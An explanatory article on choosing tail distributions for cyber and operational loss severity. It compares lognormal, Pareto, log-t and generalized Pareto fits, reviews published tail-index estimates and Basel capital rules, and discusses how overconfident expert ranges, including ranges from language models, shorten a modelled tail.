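The categories overlap, since every bounded tail is thin and every power-law tail is heavy. In *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, Klar (2023) uses an equivalent test that calls a tail heavy if the mean of exp(λX) is infinite for every positive λ. "Almost constant" means precisely that L(tx) / L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed positive t.

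The lognormal has a heavier tail than an exponential distribution but a lighter one than a power law. The logarithm of P(X > x) falls in proportion to x under an exponential tail, in proportion to ln x under a power law, and roughly in proportion to (ln x)² under a lognormal. For large losses, (ln x)² grows more slowly than any multiple of x but faster than any multiple of ln x.

The lognormal's moments are also all finite. The kth moment of a loss X is the mean of X^k, so the first moment is the mean, and the variance depends on the second. For a lognormal, the kth moment is exp(k × mu + k² × sigma² / 2).

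Some sources define "heavy" differently. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) offers a classification in which a tail is light if all positive moments are finite, which would make the lognormal light. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) puts the lognormal in a separate class between exponential and power-law tails. Calling losses "heavy-tailed" may therefore mean only that a lognormal fits them, or that their tail is much heavier than a lognormal's.

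### The tail index

The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. If theta is the smallest possible loss, then for any x above it:

P(X > x) = (theta / x)^alpha

The exponent alpha is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is 10^alpha times less likely, which is a hundred times when alpha is 2 but only about three times when alpha is 0.5.

Whether the mean is infinite depends on how much each tenfold band of the tail, such as $100 million to $1 billion or $1 billion to $10 billion, adds to it. A band's contribution is the chance of a loss in that band times the average size of such a loss. From one band to the next, the size rises tenfold and the chance falls by a factor of 10^alpha, so the contribution changes by a factor of 10^(1 − alpha). If alpha is 1.5, each band adds about a third as much as the one before, and the total is finite. If alpha is 1, every band adds the same amount,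 and if alpha is below 1, each band adds more than the one before. Because there is no last band, the total is infinite in both cases.

The same argument applied to squared losses shows that the variance is infinite when alpha is 2 or less. An alpha between 1 and 2 therefore gives a finite mean and an infinite variance.

An analyst can still draw an exceedance curve when the mean is infinite, because every percentile is finite, but averages become useless. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that the average of independent draws from such a distribution grows towards infinity as the draws accumulate. Any simulation still gives a finite average, but it depends on how many years the analyst simulated. Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a chosen percentile, is also infinite.

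### Average overshoot above a threshold

The mean excess gives a more intuitive way to compare tails. It is the average amount by which a loss exceeds a threshold u, among the losses that exceed it:

e(u) = mean of (X − u), given X > u

If an organisation's loss has already passed a threshold, such as $100 million, the mean excess is how much more it should expect to lose. According to *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015), the mean excess rises with the threshold for a heavy tail, stays constant for an exponential one and falls for a light one.

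In the running example, the triangular distribution with absolute limits has a mean excess of $30 million above a threshold of $10 million, but only $10 million above $70 million, because that threshold is close to the maximum. The lognormal's mean excess grows, but more slowly than the threshold, from $39 million at a threshold of $10 million to $115 million at $100 million and $561 million at $1 billion.

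For a Pareto tail, the mean excess over a threshold u is u / (alpha − 1), so it grows in proportion to the threshold. With an alpha of 1.5, the mean excess is twice the threshold, so losses above $100 million average $300 million and losses above $1 billion average $3 billion. The mean excess grows without limit as alpha falls towards 1, and it is infinite at every threshold when alpha is 1 or below.

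An infinite mean is a problem for analysts who plot the mean excess of recorded losses to judge the tail. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, proved that the plot settles on a straight line if the tail is a power law with a finite mean. If the tail index alpha is below 1, the mean is infinite and the plot approaches a random curve, so the analyst must know that the mean is finite before trusting the plot. Klar's alternative takes pairs of losses above a threshold and averages their difference divided by their sum. That average always exists, and for a Pareto distribution it is the same at every threshold, about 0.39 when alpha is 1 and higher when alpha is lower.

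### A Pareto curve through the expert's range

An analyst can fit a Pareto distribution to the same two percentiles as the lognormal. With L and U again as the ends of the range:

(theta / L)^alpha = 0.95

(theta / U)^alpha = 0.05

Dividing the first equation by the second removes theta and leaves (U / L)^alpha = 19, so:

alpha = ln 19 / ln(U / L)

For a 90% interval of $1 million to $100 million, alpha is 2.944 / 4.605 = 0.64, and the smallest possible loss is $0.92 million. The mean is infinite because alpha is below 1. Losses between $100 million and $1 billion contribute about $11 million to it, those between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute $26 million, and those between $10 billion and $100 billion contribute $60 million.

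Under the formula, alpha is 1 or less when U is at least 19 times L, so a pure Pareto matched to a 90% range that wide, such as $1 million to $19 million, has an infinite mean. The variance is infinite once U is at least the square root of 19 (about 4.4) times L.

Pooling risks can also make large losses more likely when alpha is this low. Suppose an organisation exchanges one such loss for a half share in each of two independent ones. If the losses had a finite mean, the exchange would make the total less variable. Chen and Wang review a proof that for independent Pareto losses with an alpha of 1 or less, the exchange raises the chance of exceeding any given amount. In the example, the chance of exceeding a very large amount rises by about 28%.

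However, the factor of 19 depends on the Pareto's shape, and the expert has said nothing to support that shape. A Pareto's density is highest at the smallest possible loss and declines from there. In the example, its median is only $2.7 million, and 22% of events cost more than $10 million, compared with half under the lognormal. A single exponent sets both the spread of ordinary losses and the tail, so a wide range forces the tail to decay slowly.

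The log-logistic distribution also has a power-law tail, but its density has a peak with losses on both sides. When it is matched to the same range, its alpha is exactly twice as large, at 1.28, and its mean is $39 million. Its mean is infinite only when U is at least 361 times L. An expert's wide range is therefore not evidence that the mean is infinite.

### A lognormal body with a Pareto tail

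Fackler, in *Reinventing Pareto*, writes that insurers rarely see a Pareto shape among small losses, although it often fits the large ones. One remedy is a spliced distribution, which uses one curve for ordinary losses and another for the tail. In the example, an analyst could keep the lognormal up to its 95th percentile of $100 million and use a Pareto tail for the remaining 5%:

P(X > x) = 0.05 × ($100 million / x)^1.5

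The alpha of 1.5 is an assumption, and published estimates for operational and cyber losses are often lower. With this value, the Pareto tail starts at $100 million with nearly the same slope as the lognormal. Fackler describes a "local Pareto alpha", which is roughly the percentage by which the chance of exceeding a loss falls when the loss rises by 1%. For the example's lognormal, it is 0.57 at $10 million, 1.47 at $100 million and 2.5 at $1 billion. Above $100 million, the Pareto tail keeps its slope while the lognormal continues to steepen.

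The two curves are identical up to $100 million. The 99th percentile of severity rises only from $260 million to $292 million, but the 99.9th rises from $756 million to about $1.4 billion. The mean rises from $26.6 million to $30.9 million, and almost half of it now comes from losses above $100 million.

### A log-Student-t curve

The log-Student-t distribution, or log-t, is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, like the lognormal, but uses Student's t instead of the normal curve. Student's t looks like a normal curve with fatter tails, and its degrees of freedom determine how fat they are. The log-t arises when an analyst is unsure of sigma, but here it is just another curve that fits the range.

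With 4 degrees of freedom, the 95th percentile of Student's t is 2.132, compared with 1.645 for the normal distribution, so the scale that matches the range is ln(U / L) / (2 × 2.132) = 1.08. The median is still $10 million, but the 99th percentile is $572 million and the 99.9th is about $23 billion.

The log-t's tail falls only as a power of ln x, which is slower than any power of x. The appendix to the actuarial textbook *Loss Models* notes that the distribution has no positive moments, so its mean is infinite for any number of degrees of freedom. The Pareto still has the higher 99.9th percentile, at $45 billion, because the log-t's slower decline matters only far enough into the tail. At the 99.99th percentile the log-t is higher, at $13 trillion compared with the Pareto's $1.7 trillion.

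*On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows the same problem without logarithms. It fits a normal curve, a Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom and a Cauchy curve (a Student's t with 1 degree of freedom) to one expert's judgements, and their tails differ widely. To address this, it suggests asking the expert for more percentiles.

### The curves compared

The table shows event severity in millions of dollars for each curve, calculated from the running example. The triangular and PERT rows use a most likely value of $10 million.

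| Curve | Tail | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT, absolute limits | Bounded | 54 | 68 | 81 | 23.5 |
| Triangular, absolute limits | Bounded | 79 | 91 | 97 | 37.0 |
| Triangular, percentiles | Bounded | 100 | 116 | 125 | 42.6 |
| PERT, percentiles | Bounded | 100 | 129 | 156 | 39.1 |
| Weibull | Heavy | 100 | 163 | 257 | 30.7 |
| Lognormal | Heavy | 100 | 260 | 756 | 26.6 |
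| Lognormal with Pareto tail | Power law, alpha 1.5 | 100 | 292 | 1,360 | 30.9 |
| Log-logistic | Power law, alpha 1.28 | 100 | 364 | 2,200 | 38.8 |
| Log-t, 4 degrees of freedom | Slower than any power law | 100 | 572 | 23,200 | Infinite |
| Pareto | Power law, alpha 0.64 | 100 | 1,240 | 45,400 | Infinite |

The 99th percentile of severity, which is also the 99.9th percentile of yearly loss, ranges from $68 million to $1.24 billion depending on the curve. At the 99.9th percentile of severity, the highest figure is about 560 times the lowest. Even the six unbounded curves, which all match both of the expert's figures, differ there by a factor of more than 170.

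The mean is a poor guide to the size of extreme losses. Among the curves with a finite mean, the largest mean is less than twice the smallest, and it belongs to a triangular distribution that cannot produce a loss above $129 million. Two analysts could agree closely on the average cost of an event and still disagree widely about the cost of the worst event in a thousand.

### Extreme value theory and the missing parameter

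Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small observations, offers a reason to prefer one family of tails. For a loss that exceeds a high threshold u, it approximates the distribution of the overshoot y with a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + xi × y / beta)^(−1 / xi)

The generalized Pareto distribution has two parameters. The scale, beta, stretches the tail, and the shape, xi, determines its type: a power law with an alpha of 1 / xi if xi is positive, exponential if xi is zero, and bounded if xi is negative. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, this distribution's approximation of the tail becomes exact for a large class of distributions as the threshold approaches the largest possible loss. An analyst can therefore model the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution, much as the central limit theorem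 lets them work with averages.

Fackler thinks insurers may overrate the theorem, because the convergence can be extremely slow. The lognormal, for example, has a xi of zero in the limit, so its overshoots should look exponential. But an exponential tail fitted above $100 million has a mean excess of $115 million at every higher threshold, while the lognormal's mean excess rises to $561 million at a threshold of $1 billion. Fackler adds that if losses have an upper limit, a "high enough" threshold might be only five dollars below that limit.

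Even where the approximation is good, the expert's range cannot determine xi. The range sets the chance of a loss above $100 million at 5%, while beta and xi both describe how losses are distributed above that amount. *Quasi-conjugate Bayes estimates for GPD parameters and application to heavy tails modelling* (2011) gives a way to inform both parameters from expert opinion, but the expert has to name two rare values and the probability of exceeding each.

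Suppose the expert in the example adds only that one event in 100 would cost more than $300 million. For any xi, the analyst can find a beta that fits:

| Shape (xi) | Type of tail | 99.9th percentile of severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential | $586 million |
| 0.5 | Power law, alpha 2 | $1.08 billion |
| 1 | Power law, alpha 1, infinite mean | $2.55 billion |

To choose between these rows, the expert would have to estimate something like the 99.9th percentile directly, which is the figure the analyst wanted from the model.

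Past losses do not always determine the shape of the tail either. Hardy and Saunders (2022), in *Chapter 5 of Quantitative Enterprise Risk Management*, fitted a generalized Pareto to losses from 179 US hurricanes and tropical storms between 1940 and 2012. The estimated xi was 0.75 with a threshold of $20 billion, which 19 storms exceeded, and 1.2 with a threshold of $21 billion. Raising the threshold by $1 billion thus lowered alpha from 1.33 to 0.83 and made the mean infinite. The standard errors were 0.41 and 0.53, so neither estimate excludes the other. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, found that estimates for cyber losses also vary greatly with the method. Bousquet and Keller (2017), in *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, warn that the plausible values of xi can include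 both negative and positive numbers, in which case the analyst cannot tell whether the losses have a maximum.

### No real loss is infinite

The obvious objection to an infinite mean is that the world contains a finite amount of money, so the true mean of any real loss must be finite. Chen and Wang accept that money is finite, and Fackler suggests that most losses should be bounded by, say, 300 times the world's yearly output.

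Chen and Wang reply that infinite-mean models often fit observed losses better than the alternatives. They warn that correcting a model by imposing a bound or a thinner tail, though always possible, "may give varying or even misleading results". Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, explain that if the bound is far above the largest recorded loss, bounded and unbounded tails are almost identical over the observed range, so analysts cannot see the bound in the data. An analyst can then estimate an alpha below 1 from losses that do have a maximum. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) treats pandemic deaths as such a case, since they look like draws from an infinite-mean distribution but cannot exceed the world's population.

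The objection is therefore correct about real losses, but it does not make the average reliable. When a model has an infinite mean, the average loss is determined by whatever limit applies in reality. Capping the example's Pareto losses at $10 billion gives a mean of $71 million, and raising the cap to $100 billion increases the mean to $166 million. The same change adds less than $2,000 to the lognormal's mean of $26.6 million. An analyst using the lognormal can therefore leave a distant limit vague, but the expected loss under a Pareto this heavy is unknown until someone establishes the limit.

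## What recorded cyber and operational losses show about the tail

Recorded losses could in principle show which of these curves is right. In the main studies of cyber losses, every power-law fit implies an infinite variance, but only some of these fits also imply an infinite mean. A lognormal also describes much of the same data.

### Three power-law estimates

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 data breaches, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. They measured each breach by the number of personal identities exposed, such as credit card or social security numbers. For breaches of more than about 70,000 identities, they estimated a tail index of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1, using maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. They found no significant difference between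 businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

A tail index for the number of records breached cannot be applied directly to financial losses, because large breaches cost less per record. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2022*, a study of cyber losses, estimates that the chance of a breach costing at least $10 million is 10.8% for 10,000 records and only 52.9% for a billion. If cost rose with the square root of the number of records, a tail index of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for losses, and the mean loss would be finite.

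In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) studied financial losses using a commercial database from Advisen with 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Fewer than 3% of these events (3,792) had both a recorded loss and the company details they needed. They applied the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest losses to a threshold, then inverts the result to give a tail index. The typical estimate was below 0.5 across event types and business sectors. They concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean, which could make them uninsurable.

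Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the mean loss is finite. Their data were complaints to the French Gendarmerie between July 2015 and April 2019, of which 60,985 gave a positive loss. The median was €522 and the largest was €8.1 million. They fitted a lognormal to losses up to about €10,000 and a generalized Pareto above that, and an algorithm chose where the two curves met. The tail index was 1.24, and the mean is finite when the index is above 1.

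| Study | What it measured | Sample | Method | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities per breach | 956 | Maximum likelihood above 70,000 identities | 0.7 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | Company losses | 3,792 | Hill | Typically below 0.5 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Losses in police complaints | 60,985 | Lognormal with generalized Pareto tail | 1.24 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | The same losses | The same | Maximum likelihood above €10,000 | 1.02 |
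| Dacorogna and colleagues | The same losses | The same | Hill above €10,000 | 1.04 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The two studies of monetary losses covered different victims. Most of the French complaints came from individuals, and the Gendarmerie does not cover big cities such as Paris and Lyon. Advisen's records include large corporations, which can lose far more than an individual. Both results could therefore be right for their own populations.

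Losses also enter the two databases differently. Advisen collects events from news reports, regulators and breach notifications, so a loss appears only if it became public and someone put a figure on it. The French data include a loss only if the victim filed a complaint, and Dacorogna and colleagues cite an estimate that there were about 250 times as many ransomware cases as complaints.

The choice of threshold also matters, because the generalized Pareto approximates only the tail. For their regression models, Malavasi and colleagues used the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the generalized Pareto. In eight of their 14 categories, they therefore used every loss, including one of only $50. The test also had little chance of rejecting a poor fit in very small categories, such as IT processing errors, which had 39 losses.

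Even with the same data, whether the mean looks safely finite can depend on the estimator. Maximum likelihood and Hill both put the French index just above 1, with 95% intervals that extend below 1. Other ways of choosing the threshold gave values from 1.15 to 1.61. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer 1.24 because their curve follows the very largest losses more closely. The curve fits less well lower in the tail, where it puts the 99.5th percentile at 13 times the mean loss, compared with 25 times in the data. Victims also tend to report round numbers, and the researchers' algorithm set the threshold at €9,999, just below €10,000.

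The 95% range of 1.21 to 1.26 therefore understates the uncertainty. It shows how much the estimate changes when a tenth of the data is left out and the method stays the same. The French data make an infinite variance likely and a finite mean plausible.

### Cyentia's lognormal fits

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) also used Advisen's database but concluded that losses follow a lognormal distribution, with a median of $196,000 and a mean of $19 million. For the 2022 edition, Cyentia tested several distributions on 1,893 losses from 2012 to 2021 and again chose the lognormal. The lognormal fitted well up to about $1 billion but predicted too few larger losses.

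The 2022 edition reports a median of $259,000 and a 95th percentile of $52 million. A lognormal with this median and 95th percentile has a sigma of 3.22, more than twice the running example's 1.40, and a mean of $47 million, but the recorded mean is a little over $25 million. The breach model in *Risk Quantification Prototype* has a sigma of 3.06, which would give a mean of $28 million with the same median, so a 5% reduction in sigma lowers the mean by 40%.

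The recorded mean is unstable too. The largest loss, $12 billion, is about a fifth of the $57 billion total. Without it, the mean would be about $6 million lower.

Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) covers losses from 2015 to 2024, seven years of which were also in the previous edition. The median loss is $603,000, the 95th percentile $32 million and the mean $14 million. A lognormal fitted to the median and 95th percentile has a sigma of 2.41. Its 99.9th percentile is $1.0 billion, compared with $5.5 billion for the 2022 figures. An analyst who updated such a model from one edition to the next would cut the estimated one-in-a-thousand loss by about four-fifths.

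The newer data also look less lognormal. The geometric mean, which equals the median in a lognormal distribution, is only $464,000. Cyentia Institute attributes the difference to a growing number of small losses from accidental disclosures, possibly because new rules require companies to report them. A single curve now has to fit both these small incidents and much costlier ones such as ransomware.

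The Cyentia Institute studies the largest losses separately in a series called IRIS Xtreme. The first edition examined the 100 largest cyber losses from a five-year period, according to the institute's *The Information Risk Insights Study (IRIS) Series*. The institute's undated talk abstract *A Tale of Two Tails* lists a 2026 edition as forthcoming.

### Telling a lognormal from a power law

Cyentia and Malavasi's team drew on the same database for overlapping years, but Cyentia chose a lognormal, while Malavasi's team found infinite means. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a lognormal with a large sigma resembles a very heavy power law over most of the range where there are data.

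Suppose losses follow the lognormal implied by the 2022 figures, which has a finite mean of $47 million. The table shows the tail index that the Hill estimator would give in a large sample, depending on how many of the losses the analyst uses.

| Share of losses used, from the largest down | Hill estimate of the tail index |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39 |
| 25% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.92 |

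Every estimate is below 1, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. On a log-log plot, this lognormal is less steep than a power law with an index of 1 up to about $3.3 billion, and only about three of 1,893 losses would exceed that. The Hill estimates that Malavasi and colleagues report are therefore compatible with a lognormal, which makes them weak evidence for an infinite mean, though they don't show that losses are lognormal.

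The estimate in the table rises with the threshold, whereas for a true Pareto it would stay level, and this difference could help tell the two apart. But the top 1% of 1,893 losses is only 19 losses, so the standard error of the last estimate would be about 0.21, and an analyst could not reliably distinguish 0.92 from 0.74.

The largest loss is not decisive either. A sample of 1,893 losses drawn from this lognormal would contain 0.8 losses above $12 billion on average, so the recorded maximum is unsurprising. A good fit to the rest of the data is weak evidence about the tail, since 95% of the losses are below $52 million.

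Maillart and Sornette formally tested the power law against a stretched exponential, a more flexible curve that approaches a power law as one of its parameters approaches zero. The more flexible curve was needed below 70,000 identities, but the power law was sufficient above that. This supports a power law over the range they examined, although they did not test it against a lognormal.

### What missing losses do to each fit

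Small losses are the most likely to go unrecorded. The Cyentia Institute suspected that its 2020 sample leaned towards larger breaches, because minor ones seldom make headlines or require disclosure. Maillart and Sornette argued that their catalogue must have missed a huge number of small thefts from infected home computers.

These gaps can seriously distort a lognormal fitted to all the recorded losses. Suppose true losses follow the running example's lognormal, but nobody records a loss below the median of $10 million. The recorded losses are larger on average and less spread out, so fitting a new lognormal to their logarithms gives a median of $31 million and a sigma of only 0.84. The fitted 99.9th percentile is $415 million, while the true figure is $756 million for all events and $1.0 billion for those large enough to be recorded. An analyst who knows the cut-off can correct for it,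 but public databases rarely have a clean cut-off.

If an analyst fits a power law only to losses above a high threshold, and every loss above it is recorded, missing records of smaller losses don't change the estimated tail index. They do affect the estimated share of events that exceed the threshold, which the analyst also needs.

The estimated tail index is too low when the chance of recording a loss keeps rising with its size above the threshold. Suppose the true index is 1.1 and a loss ten times as large is 1.5 times as likely to be recorded. The recorded losses then have an index of about 0.92, which implies an infinite mean even though the true mean is finite. The estimate is too high if companies conceal their largest losses or never finish adding them up.

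### Banks' operational losses and the Basel rule

Banks have recorded their losses more systematically. Their operational losses include those from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and processing errors. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004), Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy analysed about 47,000 losses from 89 banks. He fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses in each of eight business lines, and the estimated mean was infinite in six of them.

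In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006), Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin showed that when losses have an infinite mean, one enormous loss can dominate a bank's total, and combining business lines can increase the capital it needs. They also warned that contaminated data, or a mixture of different kinds of loss, can make the estimated mean infinite. The same warning applies to cyber databases that combine small disclosures with major intrusions.

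Two papers by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied losses at individual banks. *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, NBER working paper, 2005) found that losses of the same type were similar across six large banks, which gives some support to pooling data across banks. *A Tale of Tails* (Dutta and Perry, 2006) found that different distributions gave vastly different capital estimates for the same bank, and that some gave unreasonable estimates despite passing statistical tests of fit. Dutta and Perry preferred the g-and-h distribution, a transformed normal distribution with separate parameters for skew and tail weight.

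These differences mattered in practice because the Basel II accord of 2004 let banks use their own models to set capital for operational risk, with their supervisors' approval. The models had to estimate the 99.9th percentile of yearly loss. Malavasi and colleagues note that banks had to combine their own losses with external data, expert scenarios and information about their business and controls. Even with these additions, banks had only a few years of records from which to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

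The Basel Committee withdrew this option in its final Basel III reforms of December 2017 because it found the models too complex and their results too hard to compare between banks. The replacement is a standard formula based on a bank's income and expenses and, for larger banks, its average losses over ten years. The agreed starting date was January 2023, though some countries adopted it later. The withdrawal shows that regulators with access to unusually good data no longer trusted banks' own estimates of this percentile, but it doesn't show that bank losses have an infinite mean.

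### What a pooled tail can tell one firm

A pooled tail describes losses across many organisations, and its shape may come largely from differences in their size. Maillart and Sornette examined breaches at 269 universities and 105 public companies. The largest breaches grew faster than the organisation, roughly as the number of employees to the power of 1.3. This scaling, combined with the mix of many small organisations and a few enormous ones, was enough to explain the index of 0.7. They inferred that within one organisation, small and large breaches are about equally likely, up to a limit that depends on its size. Breach sizes at a firm that holds 200,000 customer records therefore don't follow a scaled-down version of the pooled power law.

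Monetary losses show a similar effect. The first two columns of figures below come from the Cyentia Institute, and the last two are calculated by assuming that losses in each group are lognormal.

| Yearly revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile | Implied sigma | Implied 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | 1.97 | $35 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million | 1.99 | $48 million |
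| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | 2.15 | $267 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266 million | 2.92 | $1.9 billion |
| All firms | $603,000 | $32 million | 2.41 | $166 million |

A firm with revenue below $100 million that used the pooled curve would overstate its 99th percentile almost fivefold, while a firm with revenue above $10 billion that did so would understate it by a factor of nearly 12.

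Pooling also mixes years and types of event. Cyentia Institute estimates that the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, while the 90th percentile rose proportionally less, from $6.0 million to $28.5 million. The 90th percentile fell from $221 million to $7.4 million for system intrusions but rose from $5.0 million to $27.6 million for ransomware. Pooled data that include intrusions from 2008 would therefore give a firm worried mainly about ransomware little useful information from those events.

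A regression can adjust the pooled curve for a firm's size, sector and location, but the adjustments may be unreliable. When Malavasi and colleagues replaced each loss with its rank, so that extreme losses no longer dominated, most firm characteristics stopped being statistically significant. A few very large losses had apparently produced many of the effects in their earlier regressions.

Pooled data are more useful for checking an expert's range than for supplying a tail index. The range in the running example spans a factor of 100. For firms with revenue below $100 million, the group with the smallest implied sigma, a 90% range of recorded losses would span a factor of about 650. Some of that spread reflects differences between firms, so an expert who knows one organisation well can reasonably give a narrower range, but the analyst should ask what knowledge justifies it.

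## Expert ranges that are too narrow

The curves so far use the expert's figures without adjustment, including the 5% chance that an event costs more than $100 million. This is only right if the expert is well calibrated, meaning that their 90% ranges contain the true value nine times in ten. In most experiments, people's ranges contain it far less often. A range that is too narrow gives a sigma that is too small and a simulated tail that is too short.

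### Hit rates in experiments

The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value. Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982) describes an early test. Participants gave the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of ten quantities, such as the percentage of first-year students who preferred bourbon to scotch (Park and Budescu, *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, 2015). Half of the true values should have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but the hit rate was about a third, according to a blog post, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). A research summary quoted by Daily Speculations reports that 20% to 50% of true values fall below the 1st percentile or above the 99th, when only 2% should.

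In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked participants to estimate numerical facts, such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. When participants gave 80% ranges, only 39% of the ranges contained the answer.

Expertise doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that 90% ranges contain the true value about 50% of the time in typical studies. They asked information technology professionals and university students about both the technology industry and the students' university. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

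The largest collection of data on professional judgement comes from Roger Cooke's method, in which experts estimate quantities from their own field whose true values are known or soon will be. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, analysed 516 experts in 49 studies on subjects such as volcanoes, terrorism and airport safety. A statistical test rejected the calibration of 383 of them, or 74%, at the 5% level. The test also rejects experts whose estimates are consistently too high or too low, so narrow ranges may not explain every failure. But many of the experts answered only about ten questions, too few for the test to detect moderate overconfidence.

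Many of these experiments concern single facts, such as a date, whereas a severity range describes how much future losses vary, so the exact hit rates may not apply to losses. They are still a good reason for an analyst to doubt an untested 90% range.

### Language models as experts

An analyst might ask a language model for ranges instead. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Depending on the model, the ranges contained the true answer between 9% and 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve the results. Newer models may do better.

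*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small language models that are now old on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the right order of magnitude about 65% of the time.

### What a narrow range does to the tail

Suppose the expert's range of $1 million to $100 million really has an 80% chance of containing the loss. The ends are then the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the correct divisor for calculating sigma is 2.56 instead of 3.29. Sigma rises from 1.40 to 1.80, and the 99.9th percentile of severity rises from $756 million to about $2.6 billion.

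The table repeats the calculation for other coverages. It assumes that the median of $10 million is right and that losses outside the range fall equally often above and below it. The last column uses a triangular distribution with a minimum of zero and a most likely value of $10 million, fitted to the corrected upper percentile.

| True coverage of the range | Sigma | Events above $100 million | Lognormal mean | Lognormal 99th percentile | Lognormal 99.9th percentile | Triangular 99.9th percentile |
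|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.40 | 5% | $27 million | $260 million | $756 million | $123 million |
| 80% | 1.80 | 10% | $50 million | $654 million | $2.6 billion | $140 million |
| 70% | 2.22 | 15% | $118 million | $1.8 billion | $9.6 billion | $155 million |
| 60% | 2.74 | 20% | $422 million | $5.8 billion | $47 billion | $171 million |
| 50% | 3.41 | 25% | $3.4 billion | $28 billion | $382 billion | $189 million |

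The lognormal magnifies the error because it extrapolates on a logarithmic scale. The upper bound is ten times the median. If that bound is the 95th percentile, the 99.9th percentile is 1.88 times as far from the median on the logarithmic scale as the bound is, which makes it 10^1.88, or about 76, times the median. If the bound is only the 80th percentile, the 99.9th is 3.67 times as far from the median, which makes it 10^3.67, or about 4,700, times the median.

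A bounded model can look robust to an expert's overconfidence only because its shape rules out the losses that the expert missed. If the analyst enters the range as absolute limits, the triangular distribution's tail is the same whatever the range's true coverage, even if a fifth of real events would cost more than $100 million. Correcting the upper percentile helps only a little, because moving from 90% to 60% coverage raises the triangular's 99.9th percentile by 39%, compared with a 62-fold increase for the lognormal.

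The lognormal's larger figures may also be wrong. A loss of $47 billion may be more than the organisation could lose, in which case the analyst needs a maximum as well as a wider range.

### Asking the question differently

The simplest remedy is to ask for each bound separately. Soll and Klayman's participants gave one value that they were 90% sure the answer exceeded and another that they were 90% sure it did not. Together these form an 80% range, which contained the answer 57% of the time, compared with 39% when participants gave the whole range at once. If the errors follow a bell curve, ranges given at once need to be 2.5 times as wide to reach 80%, and those built from separate bounds still need to be 1.6 times as wide. *The Moon Exploded*, a newsletter essay for security teams, recommends separate bounds and a median but does not include a check of the team's hit rate.

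Another approach is to supply the range and ask how likely it is to contain the truth. In the two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged ranges instead of producing them. Language models can even be underconfident in this kind of task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave an average confidence of 80.5% in answers with a margin of 20 years either side, but 92.0% of those answers were correct. The models became more overconfident as the margin narrowed.

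Haran's dissertation extends this idea by dividing all possible values into bands and asking for the probability of each. This widened experts' ranges, sometimes enough that they were no longer too narrow. For the running example, the analyst could include bands for $100 million to $1 billion and for anything above $1 billion. The expert would then have to consider losses that a 90% range lets them ignore. The top band would still have no upper limit, so the analyst would need a curve to spread the probability within it.

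### Calibration training

Hubbard recommends training experts before using their ranges. According to a forum post, *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, his book *How to Measure Anything* describes practice on general-knowledge questions, such as the air distance from Los Angeles to New York. The data he reports on his trainees imply that this practice also improves other estimates, including forecasts.

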